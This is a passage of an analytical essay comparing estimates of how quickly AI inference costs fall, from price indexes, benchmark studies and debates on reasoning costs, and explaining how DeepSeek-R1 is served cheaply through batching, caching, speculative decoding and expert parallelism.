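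In an earlier post on the same question, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that large providers may have such economies of scale, but doubted that these explained much of the trend among the cheap hosts in their data. They also agreed with a reader that many hosts set prices for customers who want fast answers. Fast service costs more because fewer requests can share a chip, so even the lowest listed price may be above the lowest possible cost.

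### Whether open models keep up

The method also requires open-weight models to improve at the same pace as the best closed ones, though they can lag by a constant amount. Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. More recently, *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) described the open-weight GLM-5.2 as equal to or better than leading closed models on long coding tasks, at about a sixth of the price.

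The MIT group's estimate would be too high if open models were catching up with closed ones during the period studied, because open models' costs would then have fallen faster than the technology as a whole was improving. Suppose open models were nine months behind at the start and three months behind 18 months later. They would have made 24 months of progress in 18 months, and the true algorithmic rate on GPQA Diamond would be about 2.4-fold a year instead of 3.2-fold.

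The choice of open models matters more than either of these corrections. Across all open-weight models, rather than only those on the frontier, the price of a given GPQA score fell just 1.2-fold a year. After the hardware adjustment the factor is 0.85, so the typical new open-weight model needed slightly more computing than its predecessors for the same score. The MIT group suggests that developers often aim for other things, such as speed or skills that the benchmark doesn't test.

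In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) measured the energy use of 86 versions of open-weight models on the same serving software. Of the 82 setups in their main comparison, only 21 were on the frontier. The typical setup off the frontier used 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy as another that scored at least as well. The 3-fold rate therefore describes the best models for their price. It is relevant to a buyer who is free to switch, but it would be a bad forecast for a company that picked a model for other reasons.

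### The hardware divisor

The MIT group cites Robi Rahman's Epoch AI article *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year* for its 30% figure. But a 30% rise in performance per dollar lowers the price of a fixed amount of computing by only 23%, so the right divisor is 1.3 instead of 1.43. The algorithmic factors would then be 3.5 and 3.6. This small correction is well within the uncertainty, and it goes the opposite way from most of the others.

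National spending figures offer a rough check. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that US spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while raw computing capacity grew by over 200%. Capacity per dollar therefore rose about 1.25-fold a year (3 ÷ 2.4), close to the lower divisor.

Computing per dollar is less certain to be the right measure for inference. When a model generates text for only a few users at once, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so a faster processor with the same memory helps very little. Memory has also become much more expensive since the MIT data end. According to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030*, contract prices for conventional memory rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Applying the MIT split to 2026 prices would therefore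 assume a steady hardware contribution of 1.43 that may no longer hold.

The earlier post by Gundlach and colleagues did not need the divisor because it compared old and new models at prices from a single period in 2025. Hosts were then running all of them on current hardware, so any difference in price had to come from the models or the software. In a regression on open-weight models, the price per token at a given score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, fell 3- to 4-fold a year. Tracking the cheapest open model in each band of scores gave a fall of about 12-fold a year. The regression lends some support to the later estimate, since it gives almost the same number without any assumption about chips, but the 12-fold result shows that the answer still depends heavily on the method.

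### High scores and low scores

The MIT group split the GPQA models into bands by score and fitted a price trend to each. The price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold in the lowest, so the pooled figure of 5.3 averages very different trends. In the band from 40% to 60%, the price dropped suddenly and no trend line fitted well. Open-weight models in that band had no such drop, which the group took as a sign of competition.

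Prices also fell faster for high scores than for lower ones among open-weight models, so profit margins can't be the whole explanation. The group suggests that developers of stronger models may rely more on distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. Another possible reason is that models had only just reached the highest scores when the data were collected. Epoch AI's later work found that the price of reaching a score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it. A laboratory that froze its capability at today's best level might therefore see declines closer to 31-fold at first and nearer to 1.7-fold in later years.

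### The rising cost of the best model

Reaching a given score got cheaper, but running the best model available at the time got more expensive. *The Price of Progress* estimates that this cost rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. It rose despite falling prices because each new record took a larger model or much longer reasoning. If the price of inference falls 10-fold but the next record needs 100 times as much inference, that record costs 10 times as much as the last one. These estimates are based on very few models, since only seven set a record on GPQA Diamond during the study and five on each of the other benchmarks.

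Higher spending explains some of the progress in scores as well. On GPQA Diamond, the record score rose 48% faster on the logit scale than price-adjusted scores did, and models below a fixed price limit had mostly stopped improving. The difference was only 14% in mathematics and 12% in software engineering. In one case, a 10-cent run of mock AIME matched the score of a $1 run from three months earlier.

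List prices are a poor guide to this trend. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports no clear decline in the price of flagship models, but it defines a flagship as any model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens. A top model whose price drops below $5 leaves the category, so the reported trend misses that price cut.

A company using AI labor gets the full savings only if it stays at one level of capability. If it always moves its agents to the newest model, each agent-hour may cost more every year.

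### Energy and the cost of correct answers

*The Price of Progress* compares its 3-fold rate with a result from *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), which studied models small enough to run on a personal computer. The study took the best such model and the best suitable chip from each year from 2023 to 2025, and divided the share of questions answered correctly by the power the chip drew. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold over that period, with better models contributing 3.1-fold and better chips 1.7-fold.

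The match with 3-fold a year is a coincidence. The 3.1-fold gain took two years, or about 1.8-fold a year. It also measures the rise in accuracy, from 23.2% to 71.3% of questions, whereas the MIT figure measures the fall in price at constant accuracy. Accuracy can't triple again from 71%, but the price of reaching 71% could keep falling for a long time.

Hardware accounts for about a third of the gain in accuracy per watt, but about three-fifths of the gain in accuracy per joule, a unit of energy. Accuracy per joule rose 18-fold over 16 months. Models contributed about 3-fold, as they did per watt, and chips contributed 5.9-fold. The measures differ because a chip that finishes an answer in half the time at the same power is no better per watt but twice as good per joule. Joules are closer to what a provider pays for, though they leave out the price of the chip, which is usually the larger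 expense. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran one question at a time. On data-center chips, running 64 together gave 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule, so the split between models and chips may be different on a busy commercial server.

Erol and colleagues measured how quickly the cost-of-pass, the expected spending per correct answer, fell between May 2024 and February 2025. It halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems (24.5-fold a year), and every 7.1 months on the 2024 AIME (3.2-fold a year). The AIME rate is far below MIT's 11.7-fold a year for a mock version of the same exam.

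Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counts. For a problem that models can't solve cheaply, Erol and colleagues use a human expert's fee, which doesn't fall. Their curve also levels off at a minimum cost, and the halving times apply only to the part above it. If the cost starts at $10 and the minimum is $2, it falls to $6 after one halving time, not to $5. So even 3.2-fold a year overstates how fast the total cost was falling.

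The MIT group also estimated what the lowest cost would have been without certain kinds of model. Reasoning models had cut it by 81% on AIME and 74% on MATH-500, while small cheap models made almost no difference on either. Having a model answer several times and taking the most common answer saved nothing on any benchmark. In hard mathematics, the savings came mostly from a new way of training models, which supports the group's view that technical progress was a large part of the fall.

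### Newer estimates from 2026

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* splits the fall in costs differently, attributing −0.9% to chips and 103.7% to a productivity residual. The paper presents this as proof that software and model design caused nearly all of the fall. But a residual is whatever the measured inputs fail to explain, which could easily include shrinking margins, and the same paper gives those a large role after May 2024. It also gives few details of how it calculated the numbers. The MIT split is more credible because it tries to measure competition separately.

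Zhu divides the decline differently and finds that the quality-adjusted fall came almost entirely from the release of more capable models rather than from price cuts on existing ones. The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts the 3-fold rate for inference and attributes most of it to distillation. It also warns against drawing conclusions from the similarity between this rate and other researchers' estimates for training, because those describe a different kind of progress.

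*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the MIT estimate in a model of whether AI research could speed itself up without more chips or people. Tadepalli starts from the GPQA result of 3.2-fold a year, or 117 log points. Because that result is based on a small number of open models over a short period, Tadepalli combines it with three estimates of training efficiency and gets 2.5-fold, or 92 log points, with a range from 1.5- to 7.5-fold.

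In this model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires efficiency to grow faster than research effort, whose growth Tadepalli puts at 86 log points a year. It also requires AI to take over more kinds of research task quickly enough. The acceleration happened in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The MIT figure is well above 86 log points, and the combined figure is only just above it. If open models had been catching up as in the example above, the MIT figure would drop to 88.

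## Two price indexes of the AI market that show slower declines

Two papers apply economists' methods for measuring inflation when products improve from year to year to AI, and both find a much slower fall in prices than the 13-fold a year that Roodman reports. The revised version of *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, November 2026) puts the fall at about 1.7-fold a year for a token of constant quality. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) puts it at about 3.4-fold. Both papers also find that hardly any of the fall comes from sellers cutting the prices of models already on the market.

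### Matched models and constant quality

A matched-model index tracks the price of each product while it is on sale and averages the changes. A new product affects the index only from its second period, because in its first it has no earlier price to compare with. A hedonic index uses regression to estimate how price varies with quality, then measures how much the price of a given quality has changed.

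Suppose that three models are on sale at these prices per million tokens:

| | Benchmark score | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | $4 | $4 |
| Model B | 70% | $16 | $16 |
| Model C | 70% | not yet on sale | $1 |

No model's price changed, so a matched-model index shows no fall. A hedonic regression, of the logarithm of price on score and year, shows a 55% fall at a given score. A buyer who needed a score of 70% and switched from B to C saved 94%. The hedonic figure is lower because B is still for sale at $16 and counts as much as C, even if nobody buys B any more.

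Zhu points out that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models to price software in its consumer price index. If AI were priced the same way, official statistics would miss most of a decline like this one.

### Zhu's index of list prices

Zhu collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 text and code models, mostly from archived web pages. No benchmark covers all of these models, so Zhu combined 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks into one capability number per model. The method comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. Ten benchmarks that both older and newer models had taken link the scale across the years. The index then comes from this regression:

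log(price) = α + β × capability + month effect + error

Here α is a constant and β is how much the log price rises with each unit of capability. The month effects show how the price of a fixed level of capability changes over time.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the prices of continuing models fell by 7 log points a year, or 7%. With quality held constant, prices fell by 51 log points a year, or 40%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average list price rose by 7 log points a year, but the models on sale improved by an amount worth 58 log points a year at the going price of capability, which leaves a quality-adjusted fall of 51 log points.

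Prices fell in jumps when new models arrived. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data in February, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, two small versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, entered in September. The index did not fall between January and July 2026, so the annual rate averages a year of decline with half a year of no decline. Starting the period one month later lowers the rate from 51 to 43 log points.

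The first version of the paper reported a faster fall, of 73 log points a year, because it included August 2026. Zhu had taken that month's prices from live web pages and earlier prices from archived pages, and the two sources listed different offers. The index dropped sharply in August, but the median price change was zero among the 203 models priced in both July and August. The drop came from the change of source, so the revised version stops in July.

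### Dropping six suspect benchmarks

Zhu also checked whether newer models did better on any of the ten linking benchmarks than their other scores suggest, which would be a sign of contamination. Zhu could compare models from different release years on nine of the ten, and six behaved differently for newer models: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, HellaSwag, ARC and WinoGrande. Contamination would produce this pattern, but other differences between older and newer models might too.

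Leaving out all six made almost no difference to the ranking of models. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.998, where 1 means identical. The rate of price decline changed much more, at least under two of the three methods that Zhu used to handle uncertainty in the capability numbers. The table gives annual reduction factors, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| How the method treats uncertain capability | All ten linking benchmarks | Without the six |
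|---|---|---|
| Repeats the calculation with random draws from each model's plausible range (Zhu's main method) | 1.7 (1.1–2.4) | 1.4 (0.8–2.2) |
| Moves uncertain estimates toward the average for models that entered in the same month | 2.1 (1.5–2.9) | 1.4 (1.0–2.0) |
| Takes the best estimates as exact | 2.4 (1.8–3.3) | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) |

The rate changed because a price index depends on the size of the capability gaps between models as well as their order. When Zhu treated the best estimates as exact and used all ten benchmarks, a model one standard deviation more capable than another typically cost 2.7 times as much. Without the six benchmarks, it cost only 1.6 times as much. The models on sale improved by about 1.5 standard deviations either way, but that improvement had a much lower value in the second regression.

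Zhu's main method gives the slowest decline with all ten benchmarks because its random draws blur the link between capability and price. They also blur the effect of removing the six benchmarks, and under this method the change in the rate of decline could be due to chance. Zhu doesn't know which method is right. It is safest to say that list prices at constant quality fell between 1.4-fold and 2.4-fold a year, which is too wide a range to support many conclusions.

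Epoch AI and the MIT group also rely on GPQA Diamond, but their estimates, unlike Zhu's index, don't need a scale of distances between models.

### What buyers paid on OpenRouter

Zhang and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. Their weekly data cover 358 models from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. The data include how many tokens each model processed, which let them give popular models more weight. Besides capability, their regression controls for a model's speed, how much text it can handle at once, whether it is a reasoning model and whether its weights are open.

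At constant quality, prices fell 71% a year, or 3.4-fold. A matched-model index of the same market fell only 14% a year when every model counted equally. When weighted by tokens, the index rose about 11% a year, largely because the prices of two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, more than tripled from low introductory levels once the models had an established user base.

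In a typical week, only about 3.5% of models changed their list price. Developers mostly kept an old model's price the same as it lost customers. A leading model's share of spending on the marketplace halved within twelve weeks of its launch period. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for more than 80% of spending there. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release, and its price never changed.

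The savings therefore reach buyers through new models. A company that builds a product on one model and never switches can expect its price per token to fall by roughly 7% to 14% a year. To save more, it has to test a newer model, adjust its prompts and accept some changes in how the product works. It will eventually have to switch anyway, because developers stop serving a model after a median of sixteen months.

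Buyers on OpenRouter did switch, but they took most of the benefit as better models instead of lower bills, so the average price they paid per token fell only 17% a year. More recent figures from the corporate spending platform Ramp, reported by Fortune (2026), show a steeper drop in the price American businesses paid per million tokens, from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents by September. Zhu's quality-adjusted index was flat for most of that time. Both can be right, because an average price also falls when businesses choose weaker models, and the share of use going to the most advanced models dropped from 53% to 45% between early August and September.

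OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who can change models by editing one line of code. Large companies with negotiated contracts are absent, and they probably switch more slowly. Both indexes also use list prices, so they would not reflect a decline caused by growing discounts.

A model's list price can hold steady even as the cost of running it falls. Zhang and colleagues looked at 43 open-weight models sold both by their developers and by at least two independent hosts. The developer's price was typically about 3.7 times the cheapest host's. A developer charging that much more could make a model much cheaper to run and keep the savings instead of lowering its price. The slow fall in the prices of continuing models is therefore weak evidence about how fast the cost of running frozen weights has fallen.

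### Cheaper tokens and the price of a finished task

Both indexes measure the price of a token, but most buyers want a finished task. If the price per token falls to a fifth but a newer model uses five times as many tokens for the same task, the task costs the same.

Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task by multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Three versions of the calculation, covering different periods, gave annual changes of +31, +79 and −48 log points, and every interval included zero, so the data establish neither a decline nor a constant price. Artificial Analysis had measured the token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to earlier months as well. The data also include just 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI found to be the cheapest way to reach some score. They are too limited to contradict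 Epoch AI's estimate, and Zhu has withdrawn the first version's result on tasks.

### Ord and Denain on longer reasoning

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in three essays in late 2025 that longer reasoning is a lasting cost. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but having more customers doesn't lower the cost of reasoning per use.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord estimated how much reasoning models owe to longer answers. The essay compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the model that Ord assumes it was built from, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer model had gone through reinforcement learning, which both improved its answers at a given length and allowed it to benefit from thinking up to 30 times longer. Ord separated the two effects by estimating what the newer model would have scored with only as many tokens as the old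 one used:

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length (percentage points) | Gain from longer reasoning (percentage points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest level of the MATH competition problems | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

This is one pair of models from one company, and Ord notes that the same analysis needs doing elsewhere.

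Ord then argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that companies can't easily solve the problem with more training. Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that 100 times more reasoning raised a model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, and that reinforcement learning would need about 10,000 times more computing to achieve the same gain. Companies could afford such increases when reinforcement learning was a tiny part of total training, but they no longer can. Further progress would then have to come mainly from longer reasoning, which makes every use cost more.

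The third essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, applies the argument to agents, using a chart from METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Ord divides an agent's cost for a task by the hours a human would need to do it. By this measure, o3 cost about $40 an hour at its most economical task length and $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could complete half the time, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Models that could handle longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour. The chart has only a few models. METR also estimated some of OpenAI's prices, so the real figures may be several times lower.

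In a February 2026 reply for Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain accepts that new and harder tasks often need longer reasoning, but argues that the cost of reaching any given level of performance soon falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, with long reasoning, used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low-effort setting needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so an index of token prices would have shown an increase, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

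Denain puts the overall decline "very roughly" at 5- to 10-fold a year. The decline might slow as models shrink, because models below some size probably can't be capable general agents. Small models trained to imitate larger ones also seem more brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks, so the measured savings may be larger than the savings on real work.

Ord and Denain disagree less than they seem to, because Ord mostly describes the cost of the best performance available at each date, while Denain describes the cost of a fixed level of performance. The December essay also acknowledges that users may have to wait for the cost of a new ability to fall. *The Price of Progress* likewise found that the best model got more expensive to run while reaching any fixed score got cheaper. At a fixed capability level, Denain's argument is stronger, because developers have repeatedly found ways to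 reach an old score with less reasoning. Ord's argument applies to anyone who always uses the newest model, and to jobs that really need many steps.

### Why the rates differ

The main estimates compare different things:

| Study | Which models count | Unit | Period | Annual reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, same models | all that stay on sale | token | January 2025 – July 2026 | 1.07 |
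| Zhang and colleagues, same models | all that stay on sale | token | February 2024 – October 2026 | 1.16 |
| Zhu, constant quality | all with a capability estimate, equally weighted | token | January 2025 – July 2026 | 1.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, constant quality | all, weighted by use | token | February 2024 – October 2026 | 3.4 |
| *The Price of Progress*, science questions | those that no earlier model beat on price and score | benchmark run | April 2024 – autumn 2025 | 5.3 |
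| Roodman | the cheapest at each score | question | 2023 – 2026 | 13 |

The largest jump in the table probably comes from differences in which models are counted. An average over every listing includes many overpriced models that hardly anyone uses. Zhu had usage data for 56 models on OpenRouter in 2025, and at constant quality their prices fell about 7-fold that year, or about 22-fold when weighted by use. Both estimates have very wide intervals, which include Epoch AI's 13-fold rate. Prices seem to have fallen much faster for the models people choose than for the market as a whole.

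But picking the cheapest model doesn't fully explain the gap. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed capability, which fell only 1.6-fold a year for a middling level and 2.3-fold for a high one. Some of the remaining difference must come from counting questions instead of tokens. A buyer who pays per question also saves when a newer model uses fewer reasoning tokens, or when a low-effort setting is good enough. Neither saving appears in a token price, as the FrontierMath example shows. A token price can also exaggerate the saving, if the cheapest model at some score uses more reasoning tokens than the one it replaces.

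The dates also matter, but probably less. Epoch AI's data start in 2023, so they include the steep early price cuts that Zhu's index misses. But Zhu reports that an earlier index from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025. That is only 2.4-fold a year, so starting earlier doesn't seem to make an average index fall nearly as fast as the prices in Epoch AI's data. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in Epoch AI's most striking example, probably had little or no effect on Zhu's index because it came out so near the end of the period covered.

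None of these studies calculates all the rates from one set of prices and token counts, so the size of each effect remains uncertain. The matched-model rate is right for a company that keeps the same model. An economist who wants to convert spending on AI into a quantity of AI should use a quality-adjusted index weighted by use. Epoch AI's rate suits a buyer who is free to switch to the cheapest adequate model whenever one appears. A laboratory under a capability hold would be in much the same position if it could still train cheaper models of equal ability.

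## DeepSeek-R1: running the same model more cheaply

A laboratory that couldn't train new models could still save money by running its old one more efficiently. DeepSeek-R1 is a good model for studying how much this can save, because DeepSeek released its weights in January 2025 and many companies have since run it on many kinds of chip. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Most recent tests use R1-0528, a May 2025 update with different weights but the same architecture, so each token takes the same amount of computation. The average length of answers also stays the same for a model whose weights don't change, so cost per token is a fair measure here.

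### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

For every token, a chip has to move parameters from its memory to its processors and then do one multiplication and one addition with each parameter. Moving and calculating can overlap, so the slower of the two determines the speed.

During prefill, when the model reads the prompt, the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed is the limit. During decoding, when the model writes the answer, the chip fetches the parameters again for every token. The limit is then memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can move per second, and much of its arithmetic capacity sits idle.

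Decoding also depends on the KV (key-value) cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far. Without it, the model would have to process the whole text again at each step. Each user has a separate cache that grows with every token, and the chip has to read all of it to produce the next token.

Sevilla calculated the times for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with an architecture much like R1's, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond per user, while fetching the weights takes 0.9 milliseconds however many users there are. Writing 1,000 tokens takes at most half a millisecond of arithmetic per user, but the chips have to fetch the weights 1,000 times, which takes 868 milliseconds, plus half a millisecond per user for the caches.

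### Many users, one copy of the weights

Those 868 milliseconds are the same for one user as for 500, so the cheapest way to run a model is to serve many people at once. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the formula for the simplest case, a model on one chip that uses all its parameters for every token and has short texts to work on:

time per step = the larger of (*p* × *N* / *W*) and (2 × *N* × *b* / *C*)

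The first term is the time to fetch the weights, where *N* is the number of parameters, *p* is the bytes per parameter and *W* is the memory bandwidth. The second term is the time for the arithmetic, where *b* is the batch size (the number of users served together) and *C* is the number of operations the chip can do per second. Each step produces one token per user, so the chip time per token is the step time divided by *b*.

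While fetching is the slower part, adding a user doesn't lengthen the step. The two terms are equal when

*b* = *p* × *C* / (2 × *W*)

The number of parameters has dropped out, so in this simple case the best batch size depends only on the chip and the precision. A chip roughly like Nvidia's H100 does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and moves 3.35 trillion bytes, which gives a best batch of about 300. If the chip rents for $2 an hour and runs a model with 30 billion parameters at one byte each, the formula gives:

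| Users at once | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 ms | 112 | 112 | $5.00 |
| 10 | 9 ms | 112 | 1,120 | $0.50 |
| 100 | 9 ms | 112 | 11,200 | $0.05 |
| 300 | 9 ms | 112 | 33,000 | $0.017 |
| 600 | 18 ms | 56 | 33,000 | $0.017 |

Up to 300 users, the cost falls in proportion and nobody's answer slows down. Beyond that, everyone waits longer and nobody saves anything.

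Real services slow down much sooner, because the chip has to read a KV cache for each user and long texts add arithmetic. In Sevilla's calculation, bigger batches stop raising output at about 870 users per rack when prompts have 8,000 tokens, but at only 130 when they have 25,000. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports measurements from the benchmarking group MLCommons that show the same tradeoff on Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks. With five requests at once, each user got 161 tokens a second. With 1,536 requests, total output was 61 times as high, but each user got only 32 tokens a second, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token.

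Generating tokens faster for each user therefore costs more per token. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, a comparison tool from a chip research firm, running R1 on Nvidia's GB300 racks costs 5.2 cents per million tokens when each user gets 95 tokens a second, 14 cents at 167 tokens a second, and 67 cents at 240. The highest of these speeds is about 2.5 times the lowest and costs about 13 times as much. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports a similar tradeoff for Anthropic's "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 2.5 times as fast for 6 to 12 times the price. A laboratory with many separate research tasks could therefore get more work from the same chips by running many slow agents than a few fast ones.

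Splitting a model over more chips also speeds up each answer, since each chip has fewer parameters to fetch. But the chips have to exchange results several times in every layer, and the delay grows with the number of chips, so past some point adding more slows answers down. In Erdil's model, the fastest setup costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest, provided enough users arrive to fill the batches.

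### Keeping the batch full

Early serving software started a batch of requests together and started the next batch only when the longest answer had finished. Suppose four answers have 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens. The batch runs for 1,000 steps, so its four places could produce 4,000 tokens, but they produce only 1,600. With continuous batching, when an answer finishes, a new request takes its place at the next step. This is especially useful for R1, because reasoning models generate many more tokens for some questions than for others.

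Memory for the KV caches also limits the batch size. A model with R1's design stores about 35 kilobytes per token at 8 bits. Nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be, so older software reserved room for the longest one allowed. Room for 32,000 tokens takes 1.1 GB, but an answer that stops with 4,000 tokens in the cache needs only 0.14 GB. Paged storage, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2023 as PagedAttention, divides the memory into small blocks and gives a request another block only when it has filled the last one. They found that earlier systems used only 20% to 38% of their cache memory for actual tokens. Their software, vLLM, handled two to four times as many requests at the same latency.

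Software can also keep a cache after an answer is finished and reuse it for any later request that starts with the same text. Agents benefit most, because they send their whole history back to the model at every step. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the model receives 2.55 million input tokens in total, but only 100,000 of them are new. The other 96% can come from the cache. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports a similar share, over 95%, for the coding sessions in a newer SemiAnalysis benchmark.

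It is hard to find room for all these caches. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by WEKA, which sells data storage, and the cloud company Nebius. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a later model, on one server with 512 coding sessions. When the server could keep caches only in the chips' own memory, 60% of its prefill work repeated earlier work. With a large shared store on solid-state drives, it produced 3.7 times as many output tokens. WEKA has an interest in that result, but such a large gain is plausible when most of the work is repetition.

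### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle during decoding. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step, much as it processes a prompt. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one. With the standard rule for accepting tokens, the large model's answers are statistically the same as without the draft.

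If each drafted token has a probability *a* of being right, and the draft has three tokens, the expected number of tokens per step is

1 + *a* + *a*² + *a*³

At *a* = 0.8 this comes to 2.95, so the chips fetch the weights about a third as often. Sevilla uses a similar figure, a threefold gain in decoding, which becomes 1.6- to 2-fold overall because prefill doesn't get faster.

DeepSeek trained R1 with an extra part that predicts tokens further ahead, a method called multi-token prediction, so R1 doesn't need a separate draft model. In one configuration that Patel and colleagues tested, using this part cut the cost of R1-0528 from 25.1 cents to 5.7 cents per million tokens, with no significant loss of accuracy. The cost fell 4.4-fold, more than the gain in tokens per step would suggest, probably because faster steps allow a bigger batch at the same speed per user.

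The benefit shrinks when batches are large, because less arithmetic capacity is idle. It is also smaller for a mixture-of-experts model, since the drafted tokens may need different experts, so the chips must fetch more parameters to check them.

### Separate machines and scattered experts

When a new prompt arrives at a chip that is writing answers for other users, prefill interrupts that work. One solution is to run prefill on one group of chips, then send the finished KV cache to another group that writes the answer. Patel and colleagues found that R1 produced more tokens per Nvidia chip this way at almost every speed per user. On AMD's MI355X, where the software was less mature, it helped only at low speeds.

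The alternative is to cut each prompt into chunks and process them on the decoding chips, using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle. Nexithon Technologies cites research on a serving system called TaiChi, which found that sharing chips works better when users need the first token quickly, and using separate chips for prompts and decoding works better when they need the later tokens quickly. TaiChi combines the two approaches and served up to 40% more requests within its time limits than the best system of either kind.

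R1's experts create a different problem. Most of its layers have 256 experts, and each token goes to only eight of them, so an average expert handles one token in 32. On the chip in the table above, each expert would need about 300 tokens per step to keep the processors busy. That would require a batch of about 9,600 users, far more than one server can hold.

Companies therefore spread the experts over many chips that share one very large batch. Each chip holds a few experts and receives tokens from all the others. Patel and colleagues compare 32 chips that share one copy of the model with five groups of eight that have a copy each. The 32 chips together fetch about 670 billion parameters per step, while the five groups together fetch 3.35 trillion. However, sending tokens between all the chips requires very fast connections. With few users, the work is also uneven, because some experts get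 many tokens and others hardly any.

### DeepSeek's own costs

*DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) describes how DeepSeek served R1 and V3, which have the same size and design. DeepSeek spread the experts over groups of 32 chips for prefill and 144 chips for decoding. It also split each batch in two, so that the chips could process one half while exchanging data for the other.

Over 24 hours at the end of February 2025, DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. Its models processed 608 billion input tokens, of which The Decoder says 56.3% came from a cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. Each decoding server generated about 14,800 tokens a second, and each user got 20 to 22 tokens a second. A group of 144 chips was therefore serving roughly 12,700 users at once, which gives each expert about 400 tokens per step, close to the ideal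 number under the simple theory.

At $2 an hour per chip, the day cost $87,072. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists the prices behind the company's theoretical revenue:

| Tokens | Quantity | R1's price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the cache | 342 billion | $0.14 | $48,000 |
| Other input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,000 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $368,000 |
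| Total | 776 billion | | $562,000 |

This calculation gives DeepSeek's theoretical profit of 545% of cost, or about 85% of revenue, which is how companies usually state a margin. Its real revenue was much lower because DeepSeek charged less for V3, offered its website and app for free, and gave a discount at night.

The cost counts rent for the chips but not salaries or training. It also excludes servers during the hours DeepSeek moved them to research at night, when there were fewer users. A company that paid around the clock for the 278 servers DeepSeek needed at the busiest time would have spent 23% more.

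Dividing the rent by the reported speeds gives a cost of about 14 cents per million uncached input tokens and 30 cents per million output tokens. R1 was already cheap to run within weeks of its release. Other sellers had higher costs, or at least higher prices. Crusoe, a cloud company, later sold R1-0528 at $1.35 for input and $5.40 for output. Patel and colleagues estimated that Crusoe's costs were at most 23 cents and $2.96. At those costs, its gross margins would be 83% and 45%. Their estimate for output is about ten times DeepSeek's own cost, so Crusoe's true margin on output may have been much larger.

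### Fewer bits per parameter

Quantization means storing a model's numbers, or computing with them, in fewer bits. It saves memory, and it speeds up decoding because the chip has fewer bytes to move. Chips with circuits for these shorter numbers can also do more operations per second on them.

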